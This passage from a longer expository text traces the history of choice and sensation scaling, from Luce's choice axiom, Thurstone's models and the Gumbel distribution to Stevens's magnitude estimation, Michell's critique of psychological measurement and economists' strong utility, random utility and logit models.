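The link function is therefore the logistic curve, F(z) = 1/(1 + e^−z). Taking the logarithm also turns the unknown unit of v into an unknown zero for u, because multiplying every strength by 10 adds the same amount to every logarithm. Fechner and Thurstone both started from a normal curve, but Luce derived the logistic curve from the requirement that odds stay constant.

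Choices between pairs alone cannot test that requirement. Alós-Ferrer and Mihm (2024) point out in *A Characterization of the Luce Choice Rule for an Arbitrary Collection* that the axiom relates choices from sets of different sizes, so any table of pair frequencies satisfies it. The logistic formula for pairs follows only if the same strengths also determine choices from larger sets.

### The product rule

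An experimenter can test the formula with pairs. Strength ratios multiply, so the odds of a over c must equal the odds of a over b times the odds of b over c. If P(a,b) is .75 and P(b,c) is .60, those odds are 3 and 1.5. The odds of a over c must then be 4.5, which makes P(a,c) 4.5/5.5, or .818.

Luce and the philosopher Patrick Suppes called this condition the product rule and wrote it as

P(a,b) × P(b,c) × P(c,a) = P(a,c) × P(c,b) × P(b,a).

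The left side is the probability of a cycle in which a beats b, b beats c and c beats a. The right side is the probability of the reverse cycle. In the example, both are about .082.

The same rule follows from an indirect way of comparing a and c, which Hamilton and colleagues credit to Jech. We compare each with b, and count a win for a if a beats b and b beats c, or a win for c if both results go the other way. We ignore all other results. With the frequencies above, a wins with probability .75 × .60 = .45 and c wins with probability .25 × .40 = .10, so the odds for a over c are 4.5 to 1.

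Another argument starts from rating competitors by their number of wins. Suppose that, given the schedule, the win totals contain all the information the results provide about the competitors' strengths. If A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, reversing all three results leaves every total unchanged, so the ratio of the two cycles' probabilities cannot depend on the strengths. The cycles are equally likely when the competitors are equally strong, so they must be equally likely for all strengths, which is the product rule.

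The product rule may fail for a group even if every member obeys it. Suppose half the judges prefer a to b with probability .90 and b to c with probability .90, while the other half choose at random. Under the rule, judges in the first half prefer a to c with probability .988, and those in the second half with probability .50. In the pooled data, a beats b in 70 per cent of comparisons, and b beats c equally often. The rule then predicts that a will beat c in 84.5 per cent of comparisons, but a does so in only 74.4 per cent. Luce's axiom concerns one person's choices, so a researcher who pools judges must also assume that each option has a similar strength for all of them, or at least that their differences worsen the fit only slightly.

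### Normal and logistic predictions

Thurstone's Case V makes nearly the same prediction in the original example. The normal deviates of .75 and .60 are 0.674 and 0.253. Their sum, 0.928, gives P(a,c) = .823 on the normal curve, compared with the logistic prediction of .818. An experimenter would need about 55,000 judgments of each pair for this difference of half a percentage point to equal two standard errors.

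According to Hamilton and colleagues, the two models usually fit real data about equally well too.

The curves separate at longer distances. Suppose an experimenter lines up five items so that each beats the one below it in 75 per cent of trials. The models then predict how often an item will beat another that is one to four steps below it:

| Steps apart | Logistic link | Normal link |
|---|---|---|
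| 1 | .750 | .750 |
| 2 | .900 | .911 |
| 3 | .964 | .978 |
| 4 | .988 | .997 |

At four steps, the logistic curve predicts about 12 reversals in 1,000 trials and the normal curve between 3 and 4. A few thousand trials could distinguish these rates if participants never lost concentration. But a person who follows the normal curve and guesses blindly on just under 2 per cent of trials will also produce about 12 reversals, so occasional lapses of attention can hide the difference between the curves even at the distances where it is largest.

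The choice of curve therefore makes little difference to the scale for most purposes. It matters more when a researcher extrapolates, because two models that give similar odds for pairs people often confuse may give quite different odds for pairs people rarely confuse. At four steps, for example, the logistic curve gives odds of 81 to 1 and the normal curve about 286 to 1.

### Impressions that satisfy the axiom

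In 1957, Ernest Adams and Samuel Messick showed that, for pairs, Thurstone's model agrees with Luce's axiom exactly when the difference between two impressions has a logistic distribution, provided the impressions are independent and differ only in their scale values. Luce then asked what distribution the impressions themselves must have, and whether any distribution would make the model satisfy the axiom for larger sets.

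Holman and Marley found one, as Luce and Suppes reported in 1965. It is the double exponential distribution, also called the Gumbel distribution, which is skewed and has a longer tail on the high side. An impression of an option with strength v falls below x with probability

exp(−v e^−x).

An imaginary race between clocks shows why this works. Each option x has a clock that rings at a random time, and if the clock has not yet rung, it has a chance of v(x) × dt of ringing in the next short interval dt. The person chooses the option whose clock rings first. At any moment before the first ring, each clock's chance of ringing next is proportional to its option's strength v, so x is chosen with probability v(x) divided by the sum of the strengths. Taking minus the logarithm of each ringing time turns the earliest time into the highest number, and the resulting numbers have exactly the Gumbel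 distributions above. Choosing the highest Gumbel impression is therefore the same as choosing the first clock to ring, for any number of options.

Pair probabilities alone do not single out the Gumbel distribution, and the same is true of most other distributions. If the Gumbel curve is reversed so that its long tail is on the low side, the difference between two impressions still has the same logistic distribution, so every pair probability stays the same. Yellott describes another distribution that gives the same pair probabilities, derived from work by the statistician R. G. Laha. Its formula fills at least a page, and Yellott thought no one would be tempted to base a theory of choice on it.

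Choices from three options do reveal the difference. For a, b and c in the running example, three distributions give these probabilities:

| Distribution of impressions | P(a,b) | P(b,c) | P(a,c) | a chosen from all three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gumbel | .750 | .600 | .818 | .643 |
| Mirror-image Gumbel | .750 | .600 | .818 | .686 |
| Normal (Case V) | .750 | .600 | .823 | .666 |

The first two rows agree on every pair but differ by more than four percentage points when all three options are available. Even the gap between Gumbel and normal impressions is over four times as large for the three-way choice as for P(a,c). To detect this gap at two standard errors, an experimenter would need about 4,000 judgments of each set with the three-way choice, compared with 55,000 with P(a,c). Luce concluded in 1959 that a reliable test of the axiom would take several thousand observations.

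Yellott proved that the Gumbel distribution is the only one that reproduces the axiom for both pairs and triples. The economist Daniel McFadden, whose logit model uses the same formula, had separately proved a similar result under stronger conditions. Yellott's theorem assumes that impressions are independent and differ only in their scale values. Without independence, choices can't identify the distribution, because a mood that raises all the impressions on a trial equally doesn't change which one is highest.

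### Coffee, tea and milk

Yellott also looked for a reason Thurstone might have chosen the Gumbel distribution. Suppose a person can have one drink from a tray with a cup of coffee, a cup of tea and a glass of milk. On another occasion the tray holds ten identical servings of each. It seems reasonable that the chance of choosing coffee should be the same both times.

The choice axiom implies this condition, because multiplying the number of each drink by ten multiplies its total strength by ten. By itself, the condition is weaker than the axiom. But Yellott showed that the Gumbel model is the only Thurstone model with independent impressions that satisfies the condition for any number of drinks and copies, and that model implies the axiom.

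With ten cups each of coffee, tea and milk, the person compares the best of the ten impressions of each drink. If single impressions are Gumbel-distributed, the best of ten has the same distribution shifted up by log 10. The shift is the same for all three drinks, so the probability of choosing each one does not change. If single impressions are normal, the best of ten varies less than a single impression does, so the person chooses their favourite drink more often. If impressions can exceed their scale value by only a limited amount, the person will choose the favourite almost every time once there are enough cups of each drink.

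The argument assumes that a person's impressions of ten identical cups are independent, which seems doubtful. The axiom has the same difficulty with similar options. It implies that a new option takes choices from all the others in proportion to how often each was chosen, but a near-copy, like the third candidate in Thurstone's election, takes them mainly from the option it resembles.

### How the axiom fared in experiments

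Many experiments used only pairs, which made it hard to tell the axiom from its rivals. In 1969 the biologist Richard Dawkins proposed a model in which each option has a threshold, with lower thresholds for preferred options. If a fluctuating level of excitation exceeds only one option's threshold, that option is chosen. If it exceeds both, the choice is random, and if it exceeds neither, the process starts again. For the running example, this model predicts that P(a,c) is .80, close to the other two models' predictions of .818 and .823. According to Yellott, Dawkins's extensive data on pairs fit all three models very well.

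With three options, Dawkins's model predicts that the worst will be chosen exactly two thirds as often as it is in a direct comparison with the best, however good the middle option is. Yellott thought this prediction was too strong to be generally true, but an experiment that used only pairs could not test it.

*Theoretical and empirical comparison of Luce's choice model and logistic Thurstone model* later reported evidence against a choice model based on Luce's theory. Two undergraduates sorted eight sounds into eight categories of loudness, once under neutral conditions and once with payoffs that favoured some responses. The choice model and the logistic Thurstone model make different predictions when there are three or more categories. The results departed substantially from the choice model, especially when the payoffs were biased, but not significantly from the Thurstone model.

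The Thurstone model in this comparison also used the logistic curve, so using that curve instead of the normal one does not by itself explain the failure. But the experiment had only two participants, and it tested an extension of Luce's theory to categories, not direct choices among the sounds. The result is stronger evidence against that extension than against the axiom.

In "The choice axiom after twenty years" (1977), Luce wrote that perhaps the axiom's greatest strength was "as a canon of probabilistic rationality" (quoted by Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues). He regarded it as a probabilistic version of a principle that the economist Kenneth Arrow had applied to definite choices. Under Arrow's principle, removing options that a person did not pick should not change the person's choice.

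This defence relies less on experiments than Thurstone's, which justified the normal curve by how well it reproduced choice frequencies. If the axiom is a standard of consistent choice, people who violate it may be choosing inconsistently, so their behaviour does not show that the standard is wrong. But a researcher who uses the axiom to infer strengths from people's choices still needs those people to obey it, at least approximately.

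### What the strengths measure

Luce applied v to perception, utility and learning alike. It measures how strongly a person tends to choose an option, whether the question is which sound is louder or which gift is better. It does not measure how large a sensation feels. If a person needs a 4 per cent difference in weight to pick the heavier object in 75 per cent of trials, each 4 per cent step multiplies v by 3. Doubling the weight takes about 17.7 steps, so it multiplies v by about 270 million, but 200 grams does not feel 270 million times as heavy as 100. The logarithm of v rises by the same amount at each step, which gives Fechner's logarithmic scale.

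Luce stated his theory as a condition on behaviour, so he did not have to choose a distribution for Thurstone's impressions, which no experimenter can observe. Yellott remarks that anyone who accepts the axiom can treat these impressions as "redundant excess baggage", because the axiom gives the same predictions more directly. The condition also suited Luce's interest in rational choice, since it concerns how a person's choices should be consistent with one another, whatever mental process produces them. He compared it with Arrow's principle as early as 1957, and again in 1959.

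Luce also found the axiom hard to reconcile with one natural account of that process. Suppose a person sometimes picks the best of three options and sometimes the worst. If the axiom holds for both tasks, and the person calls a better than b as often as they call b worse than a, then the probability of picking an option as worst must be proportional to 1/v, where v is the option's strength. If a, b and c have strengths 4.5, 1.5 and 1, the person should pick c as worst with probability .529.

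In Thurstone's account, a person asked for the worst option would pick the one with the lowest impression. If the impressions are Gumbel-distributed, so that choices of the best option satisfy the axiom, the probability of picking c as worst is .561. Luce proved that no distribution of impressions can satisfy the axiom for both best and worst choices unless all the options are equally strong. Yellott traced the conflict to the Gumbel curve's asymmetry, since picking the lowest impression is equivalent to picking the highest under the mirror-image curve. The conflict disappears if a person looking for the worst option reverses the scale values but not the random variation.

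## Whether discrimination measures magnitude

Fechner, Thurstone and Luce all built their scales from inconsistent judgments. The psychologist S. S. Stevens objected that such a scale measures the inconsistency, not the sensation. He preferred to ask people directly how strong a stimulus seemed. From 1957 to 1961, he used their answers to argue that sensation grows as a power of the stimulus rather than as its logarithm.

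### Magnitude estimation

In magnitude estimation, an experimenter presents lights or tones one at a time, and the observer gives each a number in proportion to how strong it seems. If one light gets a 10 and the next seems twice as bright, it should get a 20. For many attributes the average numbers follow a power law,

m(x) = Ax^α,

where x is the stimulus, A depends on the range of numbers the observer happens to use, and the exponent α depends on the attribute. Zhou, Duong and Simoncelli (2024), in *A unified framework for perceived magnitude and discriminability of sensory stimuli*, give exponents of 0.33 for the brightness of a small target and 3.5 for an electric shock to the fingertips. A light must therefore be about eight times as intense to look twice as bright, whereas doubling a shock makes it feel about 11 times as strong.

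Adding up jnds gives a different scale. Suppose that the Weber fraction for light is 0.04 and that brightness grows as the cube root of intensity:

| Intensity of the light | 1 | 8 | 64 | 512 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| jnds above the first light | 0 | 53 | 106 | 159 |
| Brightness by magnitude estimation | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 |

The four lights are equally spaced in jnds. By magnitude estimation, though, the last step adds four times as much brightness as the first, so a jnd between the two strongest lights adds, on average, four times as much brightness as a jnd between the two weakest.

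The count also depends only on the Weber fraction. If shock had the same fraction as light, 0.04, a 512-fold range would contain 159 jnds for both. But each jnd would make a shock feel about 15 per cent stronger and a light look only 1.3 per cent brighter, a difference that summing jnds cannot show.

### Errors as a unit

*Toward a Resolution of the Fechner-Thurstone Legacy* (Stevens, 1961) put the objection in general terms at a symposium for the centennial of Fechner's book. Stevens argued that the just noticeable difference measures the variability of a set of judgments, so using it as a unit makes leftover noise the measure of sensation. He called this "a notion as curious as it seems improbable".

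Measuring magnitude by discrimination has an odd consequence. If a bathroom scale's readings scatter by half a kilogram, we could measure people's weight in units of that scatter. But if a repair halved the scatter, everyone's measured weight would double. Thurstone accepted a similar consequence when he allowed that practice might reduce an observer's dispersions. Two lights would then move apart on his scale, even though each looked the same as before.

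Stevens saw the same mistake in Thurstone's Case V, which assumes equal dispersions where Fechner assumed equal jnds. He asked why the idea had persisted after Fechner and become the foundation for measuring values and attitudes.

His attack was influential. According to Dzhafarov and Colonius, many psychophysicists since then have reduced Fechner's importance to his methods of measuring thresholds.

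### Replies to Stevens

A defender of Fechner can say that jnds are equal by definition. The two scales in the table are compatible, because brightness doubles every 53 jnds and either row can be calculated from the other. The jnd is also the natural unit for predicting which lights people will confuse. No experiment can refute this definition, but adopting it does not show that the quantity it defines is what people mean by brightness.

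Thurstone showed that pairs confused equally often are equally far apart only if the noise is constant along the scale. In most of the studies Eisler and Montgomery discuss, scales from magnitude estimation did not meet this condition, because the noise increased linearly with the scale value.

Magnitude estimation also has faults. The exponent for a single attribute varies considerably between experiments, and it also differs between individuals. It is usually larger when the stimuli cover a narrower range, and it is larger when the experimenter names the numbers and the observer adjusts the stimulus to match.

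A more basic difficulty is that the reported number may not be proportional to the sensation. If people reported the square of what they felt, every exponent would be twice its true value. Stevens and his colleagues avoided numbers by having people squeeze a handgrip until the effort seemed as strong as a stimulus of another kind. If both sensations follow power laws, grip force should grow as a power of the other stimulus, with an exponent equal to the ratio of the two original exponents.

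Fechner's law also implies a power function for these matches. If light of intensity *x* has brightness *a* log *x*, and a force *y* produces felt effort *b* log *y*, an observer who makes the two sensations equal exerts a force that grows as *x* raised to the power *a*/*b*. The matches can test whether Stevens's exponents agree with one another, but they cannot show that sensation follows a power law rather than a logarithm.

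The two procedures may also measure different things. Suppose an observer looks for the light that seems midway in brightness between intensities of 1 and 100. Under Fechner's law, the midpoint is 10. On the cube-root scale, it is about 22. Scales built from judged differences often follow power functions, but with exponents about half as large as those from magnitude estimation, which here would put the midpoint at about 15. Judging how different two lights look may therefore not be the same task as judging how bright each one looks and subtracting.

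Some psychologists explained the disagreement by adding a stage of processing between the two kinds of judgment. Zhou and colleagues list sensory adaptation, further sensory processing and a cognitive transformation among the proposals. Both judgments may instead depend on different properties of the same impressions.

### Many scales for the same frequencies

Let m(x) be the average impression that a stimulus x produces, and s(x) the standard deviation of those impressions. Thurstone called s(x) the discriminal dispersion. If an experimenter raises the stimulus by a tiny amount dx, the average impression rises by m′(x)dx, where m′(x) is the slope of m. Whether the observer notices depends on how large this rise is compared with the scatter. Local sensitivity is therefore proportional to

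m′(x)/s(x).

Weber's law holds when this ratio is proportional to 1/x. Two quite different sets of impressions satisfy it:

- With m(x) = log x and s(x) = c, the ratio is (1/x)/c = (1/c)(1/x).
- With m(x) = x^α and s(x) = cx^α, the ratio is αx^(α−1)/(cx^α) = (α/c)(1/x).

In the logarithmic case, stronger stimuli are harder to tell apart because the average impression rises more slowly. With a power law whose exponent is above 1, the average rises at an increasing rate, but the noise grows faster than that rate does, so stronger stimuli are still harder to tell apart. The power-law case produces Weber's law for every positive exponent, so Weber's law is compatible with all of Stevens's power laws as well as with Fechner's logarithm.

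Zhou and colleagues add a case inspired by nerve cells, in which the impression is a count of impulses whose variance equals its mean. Weber's law then holds if the mean grows as the square of a logarithm. In general, an experimenter can find noise that matches the measured sensitivity for any smoothly rising m(x).

Comparing stimuli that are further apart does not remove the ambiguity. Suppose each impression is log x plus normal noise of constant size. If we multiply every impression by a positive constant α and take the exponential, the average impression becomes proportional to x^α, and its standard deviation becomes proportional to the average. The impressions stay in the same order, so the observer's choice on each trial does not change. The logarithmic and power-law accounts therefore predict the same choice frequencies for every pair and every larger set.

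Thurstone defined the psychological scale as the one on which impressions are normally distributed, which here would be the logarithmic scale. That is a reason to use the logarithm in his calculations, but the frequencies are not evidence that sensation grows logarithmically.

### Combining discrimination with ratings

Zhou and colleagues used ratings to remove the ambiguity. They assumed that average ratings measure m(x) up to a scale factor, and that discrimination measures m′(x)/s(x). An experimenter who knows both can calculate the noise s(x). For an attribute that obeys Weber's law and Stevens's power law, the standard deviation of the impressions must be proportional to their mean, even if the impressions aren't normally distributed.

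The calculation also assumes that observers use the information in their impressions optimally, or at least fall short of optimal use by a constant factor. Zhou and colleagues measure that information with a standard statistic, Fisher information. They chose the ratio m′(x)/s(x), which is a lower bound on the square root of Fisher information, because it requires only the mean and the standard deviation.

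They tested the idea on published data for five attributes: the sweetness of sucrose, the saltiness of sodium chloride, the loudness of white noise, the loudness of a 1,000-hertz tone, and the contrast of a striped pattern. Weber's law and the power law both fail for weak stimuli, so they used more flexible formulas. For each attribute, they first fitted the measured thresholds with

local sensitivity = w/(x + d)^γ,

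where w sets the overall level, d matters mainly for weak stimuli, and γ allows departures from Weber's law. They then assumed a form of noise found in nerve cells:

s² = m + g²m².

The first term dominates when the mean response m is small, so the variance is about equal to the mean, while the second dominates when m is large, making the standard deviation about g times the mean. Setting m′/s equal to the fitted sensitivity gives a differential equation for m(x), whose solution is the predicted rating curve.

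The curves matched the average ratings well for all five attributes. Zhou and colleagues adjusted three numbers (g, a constant of integration and an overall scale factor) to fit those ratings, so this is a weaker test than predicting the ratings without seeing them. The thresholds still restricted the shape of the curve.

They also tried three simpler kinds of noise. Noise proportional to the mean fitted visual contrast poorly, and noise with variance equal to the mean fitted saltiness poorly. Both are special cases of the full formula, so neither could have fitted better than the full formula. The comparison with constant noise, which amounts to Fechner's summation of sensitivity, is more informative. Constant noise fitted less well than the full formula but generally better than the other two. It also has one fewer parameter that can affect the fit, because the noise level and the rating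 scale factor matter only through their product. The full formula therefore does have an advantage over Fechner's in these data, but part of that advantage may come from its extra flexibility.

The framework also implies that the standard deviation of repeated ratings grows in proportion to their mean. Zhou and colleagues cite several studies that found this, including one in which David Green and Luce had people rate the loudness of 1,000-hertz tones. The ratio of standard deviation to mean was nearly constant over a wide range of intensities. But people might produce the same pattern just by choosing numbers loosely, such as by wavering between 10 and 12 for a soft tone and between 100 and 120 for a loud one.

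The size of the ratio would be a stricter test. With a Weber fraction of 0.04, impressions of brightness should have a standard deviation of about 1.4 per cent of their mean, and impressions of shock about 15 per cent. Any variation in how people choose numbers would increase these percentages.

The main weakness is the assumption that ratings are proportional to impressions. Suppose that impressions follow Fechner's logarithm with constant noise, and that people report a number that grows exponentially with the impression. They would then obey Weber's law when comparing stimuli, and their ratings would follow a power law with a standard deviation proportional to the mean. The combined data would look the same. Zhou and colleagues have shown that a single set of impressions can account for both kinds of judgment, which Stevens did not attempt, but anyone who distrusts people's use of numbers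 can still defend Fechner's logarithm.

Zhou and colleagues suggest, more tentatively, that Fechner's sum measures how different two clearly distinct stimuli appear. In the table of lights, an observer might rate intensities of 1, 8 and 64 as 1, 2 and 4 and still judge the two steps between them equal, because each contains 53 jnds. Weber's law would then describe thresholds, Stevens's law ratings, and Fechner's law perceived differences. They write that this needs further experiments.

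Researchers at the University of Barcelona have taken up the proposal in work on visual contrast. Their conference abstract, *An internal representation of contrast based on magnitude estimation compatible with discrimination*, starts from the same problem, that infinitely many combinations of mean and noise fit one pattern of discrimination. A conference poster by Rodríguez-Arribas, López-Moliner and Linares (2025), *Characterizing the internal representation of contrast through magnitude estimation*, continues the work.

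### Luce's strengths and Stevens's exponents

Luce's strength v also grows as a power of the stimulus when Weber's law holds. If the probability of choosing b over a depends only on the ratio b/a, then so do the odds, v(b)/v(a). The only smooth rising function with this property is a power function,

v(x) = Bx^β,

where B is an arbitrary unit. At first this looks like support for Stevens, since Luce obtained a power law from choices alone. But the exponents are far apart. With a Weber fraction of 0.04, each 4 per cent increase triples v, so β is ln 3/ln 1.04, or about 28.

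If v grew as slowly as perceived brightness, with an exponent of one third, an observer would pick the brighter of two lights 75 per cent of the time only when it was 27 times as intense as the other. If v grew with the exponent of 3.5 found for electric shock, one shock would have to be about 37 per cent stronger than the other for the observer to do as well.

The exponent of v, β, mostly reflects how consistent the observer is. If the Weber fraction fell from 0.04 to 0.02, β would rise from 28 to about 55, although the lights need not look brighter. Stevens's objection to using noise as a unit of measurement therefore applies to Luce's scale too, although Luce's axiom doesn't mention noise.

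A researcher could make the exponents equal by taking the 84th root of v, since 28/84 is one third. As with squaring the strengths, a matching change in Luce's formula would leave every prediction the same, so the researcher would have to get the number 84 from the ratings.

### Whether sensations are quantities

Stevens and Fechner disagreed about how to measure sensation, but both assumed that it has a quantity to measure. The psychologist Joel Michell criticized this assumption in *Quantitative science and the definition of measurement in psychology* (1997). He argued that before scientists devise a way to measure an attribute, they must test whether it is quantitative, meaning that its amounts or differences add up as lengths do. He said psychologists since Fechner had skipped this test.

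Fechner defined two equal differences in sensation as adding up to a difference twice as large as either. Michell treats this as a claim that experiments could refute.

In one such experiment he describes, an observer compares two sets of three grey surfaces, A, B, C and A′, B′, C′, each ordered from dark to light. Suppose the observer judges the difference between A and B equal to that between A′ and B′, and the difference between B and C equal to that between B′ and C′. If differences add, the observer must also judge the difference between A and C equal to that between A′ and C′. People might not do so, and then their judged differences would not be quantities.

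In 1940, the non-psychologists on a committee of the British Association for the Advancement of Science concluded that psychophysical methods were not scientific measurement, which made it harder to ignore the objection that nobody had shown that sensations add. In 1946 Stevens defined measurement more broadly, as the assignment of numerals to objects or events according to rule. According to Michell, this let psychologists claim measurement without testing for additivity. Of the 44 psychology books he examined, published between the early 1950s and the early 1990s, 39 used a definition like Stevens's, and none used one resembling the traditional scientific definition, the ratio of a magnitude to a unit.

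The charge is too broad for some methods based on choice frequencies. An experimenter can run Michell's test with frequencies in place of judged differences. If people choose B over A as often as B′ over A′, and C over B as often as C′ over B′, the general formula requires them to choose C over A as often as C′ over A′, whatever the link function. Thurstone's additive criterion and Luce's product rule are more demanding, because each also specifies the link function. Data can fail each of these tests, but passing them shows only that the distances calculated from confusions add up. It doesn't answer Michell's question about the sensation itself.

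Luce had already worked on that question. In 1964 he and the statistician John Tukey published a theory of conjoint measurement, which tests for additivity using nothing but an order. Suppose a listener hears one tone in the left ear and another in the right, and says which of two such pairs is louder overall. Write (2,1) for level 2 in the left ear and level 1 in the right. If each ear makes a separate contribution and the contributions add, the listener's judgments must satisfy a condition:

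if (2,1) is at least as loud as (1,2), and (3,2) is at least as loud as (2,3), then (3,1) is at least as loud as (1,3).

Adding the first two comparisons shows why, since the contributions of level 2 in each ear appear on both sides and cancel. The test avoids the doubts about magnitude estimation because the listener assigns no numbers, and it avoids Stevens's objection to noise because the listener does not need to confuse any of the pairs. Michell names Luce, Suppes and their associates as exceptions to his charge, but says most quantitative psychologists had not noticed their work.

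Any order of pairs that fits a sum also fits a product. If the loudness of a pair is L + R, its exponential is e^L × e^R, which puts every pair in the same order. Conjoint measurement can show that loudness has an additive scale, but the order alone doesn't determine whether loudness is the sum or its exponential.

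## What economists kept and changed

By the 1930s, most economists no longer tried to measure how much more a person values one option than another. They explained demand with indifference curves, which require only that a person can rank the options. Choice frequencies offered a way to measure the size of the difference again. Lenfant (2018), in *Probabilising the consumer*, traces the idea in economics to Nicholas Georgescu-Roegen, who in 1936 introduced the probability that a consumer ranks one option above another. He drew on the psychologists' notion of a least perceptible difference. He thought the usual theory of a perfectly consistent consumer held only in the limiting case where people had plenty of time to choose. Economists hardly ever mentioned this part of his work before 1950.

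### Repeated bets

In 1944, John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proposed measuring utility from people's preferences among gambles, rather than from how often they confuse options. Under their expected utility theory, a person values a gamble at the average utility of its outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. Suppose someone is indifferent between $600 for certain and a gamble that pays $1,000 with probability 0.6 and $500 otherwise. If we set the utility of $500 at 0 and of $1,000 at 1, the utility of $600 is 0.6.

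The method requires an experimenter to recognise indifference, but people offered a bet only accept or refuse it. The statistician Frederick Mosteller and Philip Nogee, a psychology student at Harvard, solved this problem with Thurstone's method. In an experiment they ran in 1949 and published in 1951, they offered the same bet many times and called a person indifferent if he accepted it half the time. Moscati describes the experiment in *Measuring the Economizing Mind in the 1940s and 1950s*.

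Mosteller and Nogee gave ten Harvard undergraduates and five Massachusetts National Guardsmen a dollar each to play with at every session. They showed the players a poker-dice hand and told them the odds of beating it with a roll of five dice. A player who accepted the bet won a stated sum M if he beat the hand and lost 5 cents if he did not. Mosteller and Nogee kept the hand fixed and varied M because they thought people understood sums of money better than probabilities.

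They set the utility of no change at 0 and of losing 5 cents at −1. If a player beats the hand with probability p and is indifferent to the bet, then

p × u(M) − (1 − p) = 0, so u(M) = (1 − p)/p.

One hand gave the player about a one-in-three chance of winning, so the prize at which he accepted the bet half the time had a utility of 2. For someone who valued money in proportion to its amount, that prize would be 10 cents. A player who needed more than that was averse to risk. Using seven hands gave seven points on each player's utility curve.

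Mosteller and Nogee obtained curves for everyone except one undergraduate, whose choices were too erratic. The students tended to avoid risk, while the Guardsmen tended to seek it. The experimenters then used the curves to predict choices on more complicated bets, with two hands to beat and two prizes. They judged the predictions to be in the right general direction, but not as good as they had hoped.

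They borrowed Thurstone's repeated comparisons but not his rule for converting frequencies into distances. They used the frequencies only to find the point of indifference, and calculated the distances from the odds of the bet. Two players who accepted a bet half the time at the same sums therefore got the same utility curve, even if one wavered over a range of 2 cents and the other over 20. Stevens's objection that noise makes a poor unit does not apply to these curves.

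The method depends instead on expected utility theory. Ward Edwards, another of Mosteller's students, found that people bet as if the probabilities differed from the true ones. This leaves two unknowns in the equation above, the utility of the money and the player's own estimate of the odds, and one indifference point cannot determine both. In 1954, the philosophers Donald Davidson and Patrick Suppes and the psychologist Sidney Siegel tried to avoid this problem with bets whose two outcomes people treated as equally likely. They too concluded that utility could be measured. But when Davidson and Suppes replaced the money with classical records, many of the seven participants' choices were intransitive. Unlike sums of money, which differ only in size, records differ in several ways at once.

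### The strong utility model

Jacob Marschak and his colleagues wanted to recover utility from choice frequencies. Lenfant reports that Davidson and Marschak considered treating every inconsistent choice as a sign of indifference, but thought they would then find indifference almost everywhere. They decided instead to use the choice probabilities to measure utility.

The result was the general formula from psychophysics with a new name. In the strong utility model, P(a,b) = F(u(a) − u(b)), where u is now the utility of an option and F is strictly increasing. Instead of choosing a normal or logistic curve for F, Marschak and others asked what pattern in the frequencies would show that some curve fits. One such pattern is the quadruple condition. For any four options,

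P(a,b) ≥ P(c,d) exactly when P(a,c) ≥ P(b,d).

The formula implies the condition in three steps. Because F is increasing, P(a,b) ≥ P(c,d) means that

u(a) − u(b) ≥ u(c) − u(d).

Adding u(b) to both sides and subtracting u(c) gives

u(a) − u(c) ≥ u(b) − u(d),

which means that P(a,c) ≥ P(b,d).

For example, if a person chooses a over b 70 per cent of the time and c over d 60 per cent of the time, they must choose a over c at least as often as b over d. The experimenter only has to compare frequencies to test this, and a failure rules out every link function.

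The converse is harder, because frequencies can satisfy the quadruple condition and still fit no utility scale, as Dana Scott showed in 1964. Debreu (1958), in *Stochastic Choice and Cardinal Utility*, proved that a scale exists if the options also form a continuous range. Ryan (2015), in *Binary Choice Probabilities on Mixture Sets*, states this requirement, called solvability, as follows: if P(a,b) is at least π and P(a,c) is at most π, then P(a,e) is exactly π for some option e.

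Debreu's theorem removes the need to assume the shape of F, and the resulting utility is an interval scale. But like Fechner's method, it requires options that the experimenter can vary finely, such as sums of money or gambles, so it does not apply to Thurstone's 19 offences.

The quadruple condition implies strong stochastic transitivity, which says that if P(a,b) and P(b,c) are both at least one half, then P(a,c) is at least as large as the larger of the two. Strong stochastic transitivity is weaker than the quadruple condition, as an example adapted from Ryan shows. Let a, b and c have utilities of 1, 0.8 and 0.25, and suppose a person picks the better option with a probability of one half plus half the utility difference, capped at .75. Then P(a,b) is .60, while P(a,c) and P(b,c) are both .75. Strong stochastic transitivity holds, but the quadruple condition fails because P(a,b) is greater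 than P(c,c), which is one half, while P(a,c) is no greater than P(b,c). The same thing happens when frequencies reach 1, so some economists apply the strong utility formula only to probabilities strictly between 0 and 1, much as psychologists made an exception for differences that people always or never notice.

That exception matters more for preferences than for sensations. A person offered $10.00 or $10.01 will take the larger sum every time, without caring much about a cent. In a 1958 paper, Georgescu-Roegen assumed that a consumer always chooses a bundle that has at least as much of every good and more of one, however small the difference. He explained that consumers don't rely on their senses alone, because they can read quantities off a physical scale. People who lift weights behind a screen cannot. A person can therefore always tell which of two options is better without strongly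 preferring that option.

### Random utility

Marschak and H. D. Block also developed a second model, closer to Thurstone's. In a random utility model, the utilities vary, and the person chooses whichever option has the highest utility on that occasion. Block and Marschak did not require the utilities to be independent or normally distributed. The model then allows any mixture of rankings, including one in which the majority preferences form a cycle. For example, a third of a group might rank a above b above c, a third b above c above a, and a third c above a above b. Two thirds then prefer a to b, two thirds b to c, and two thirds c to a. No strong utility scale fits the group, even though each member's preferences are consistent.

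Random utility still limits such cycles. At most two of the three statements "a beats b", "b beats c" and "c beats a" can be true in any one ranking, so the three choice probabilities add up to at most 2. For the group just described, they add up to exactly 2.

Lenfant reports that Marschak concluded one cannot tell from choices alone whether a person alternates between two options because they are equally desirable or because the person doesn't know enough about them. The difference matters for prediction because someone who lacks information may choose differently after learning more.

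### McFadden's change of meaning

In the 1970s, the economist Daniel McFadden kept Luce's formula and Thurstone's picture of variable utilities, but changed what the variation meant. He divided the utility of option i into two parts:

U(i) = V(i) + e(i).

V(i) is the part that an analyst can calculate from observed facts, such as the price of a bus ticket, the length of the trip and the traveller's income. e(i) covers everything the analyst does not observe about the option or the person. The traveller may know exactly why she prefers the bus, and her choice may look random only because the analyst does not know her reasons.

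The background paper for the economics Nobel Prize (2000) describes the main difference from Thurstone and Luce as McFadden's treatment of a person's choice as deterministic, where the psychological interpretation treats it as intrinsically probabilistic. In his Nobel lecture, McFadden (2000) contrasted his approach with earlier demand theory, which had attributed departures from average behaviour to errors in the data rather than to unobserved differences between people.

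Economists hardly changed the mathematics. McFadden (1976), in *Quantal Choice Analysis*, pointed out that a person who draws a new utility function for each choice produces the same probabilities as people drawn at random, one per choice, from a population whose utility functions are fixed but differ from person to person. He thought this made Thurstone's model appealing to economists, because each member of the population could be fully rational.

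Pooling responses from different people was a weakness when Thurstone scaled offences. It was not a weakness for McFadden's purpose, because a transport planner needs to know how many people will take the train, not whether any of them hesitate.

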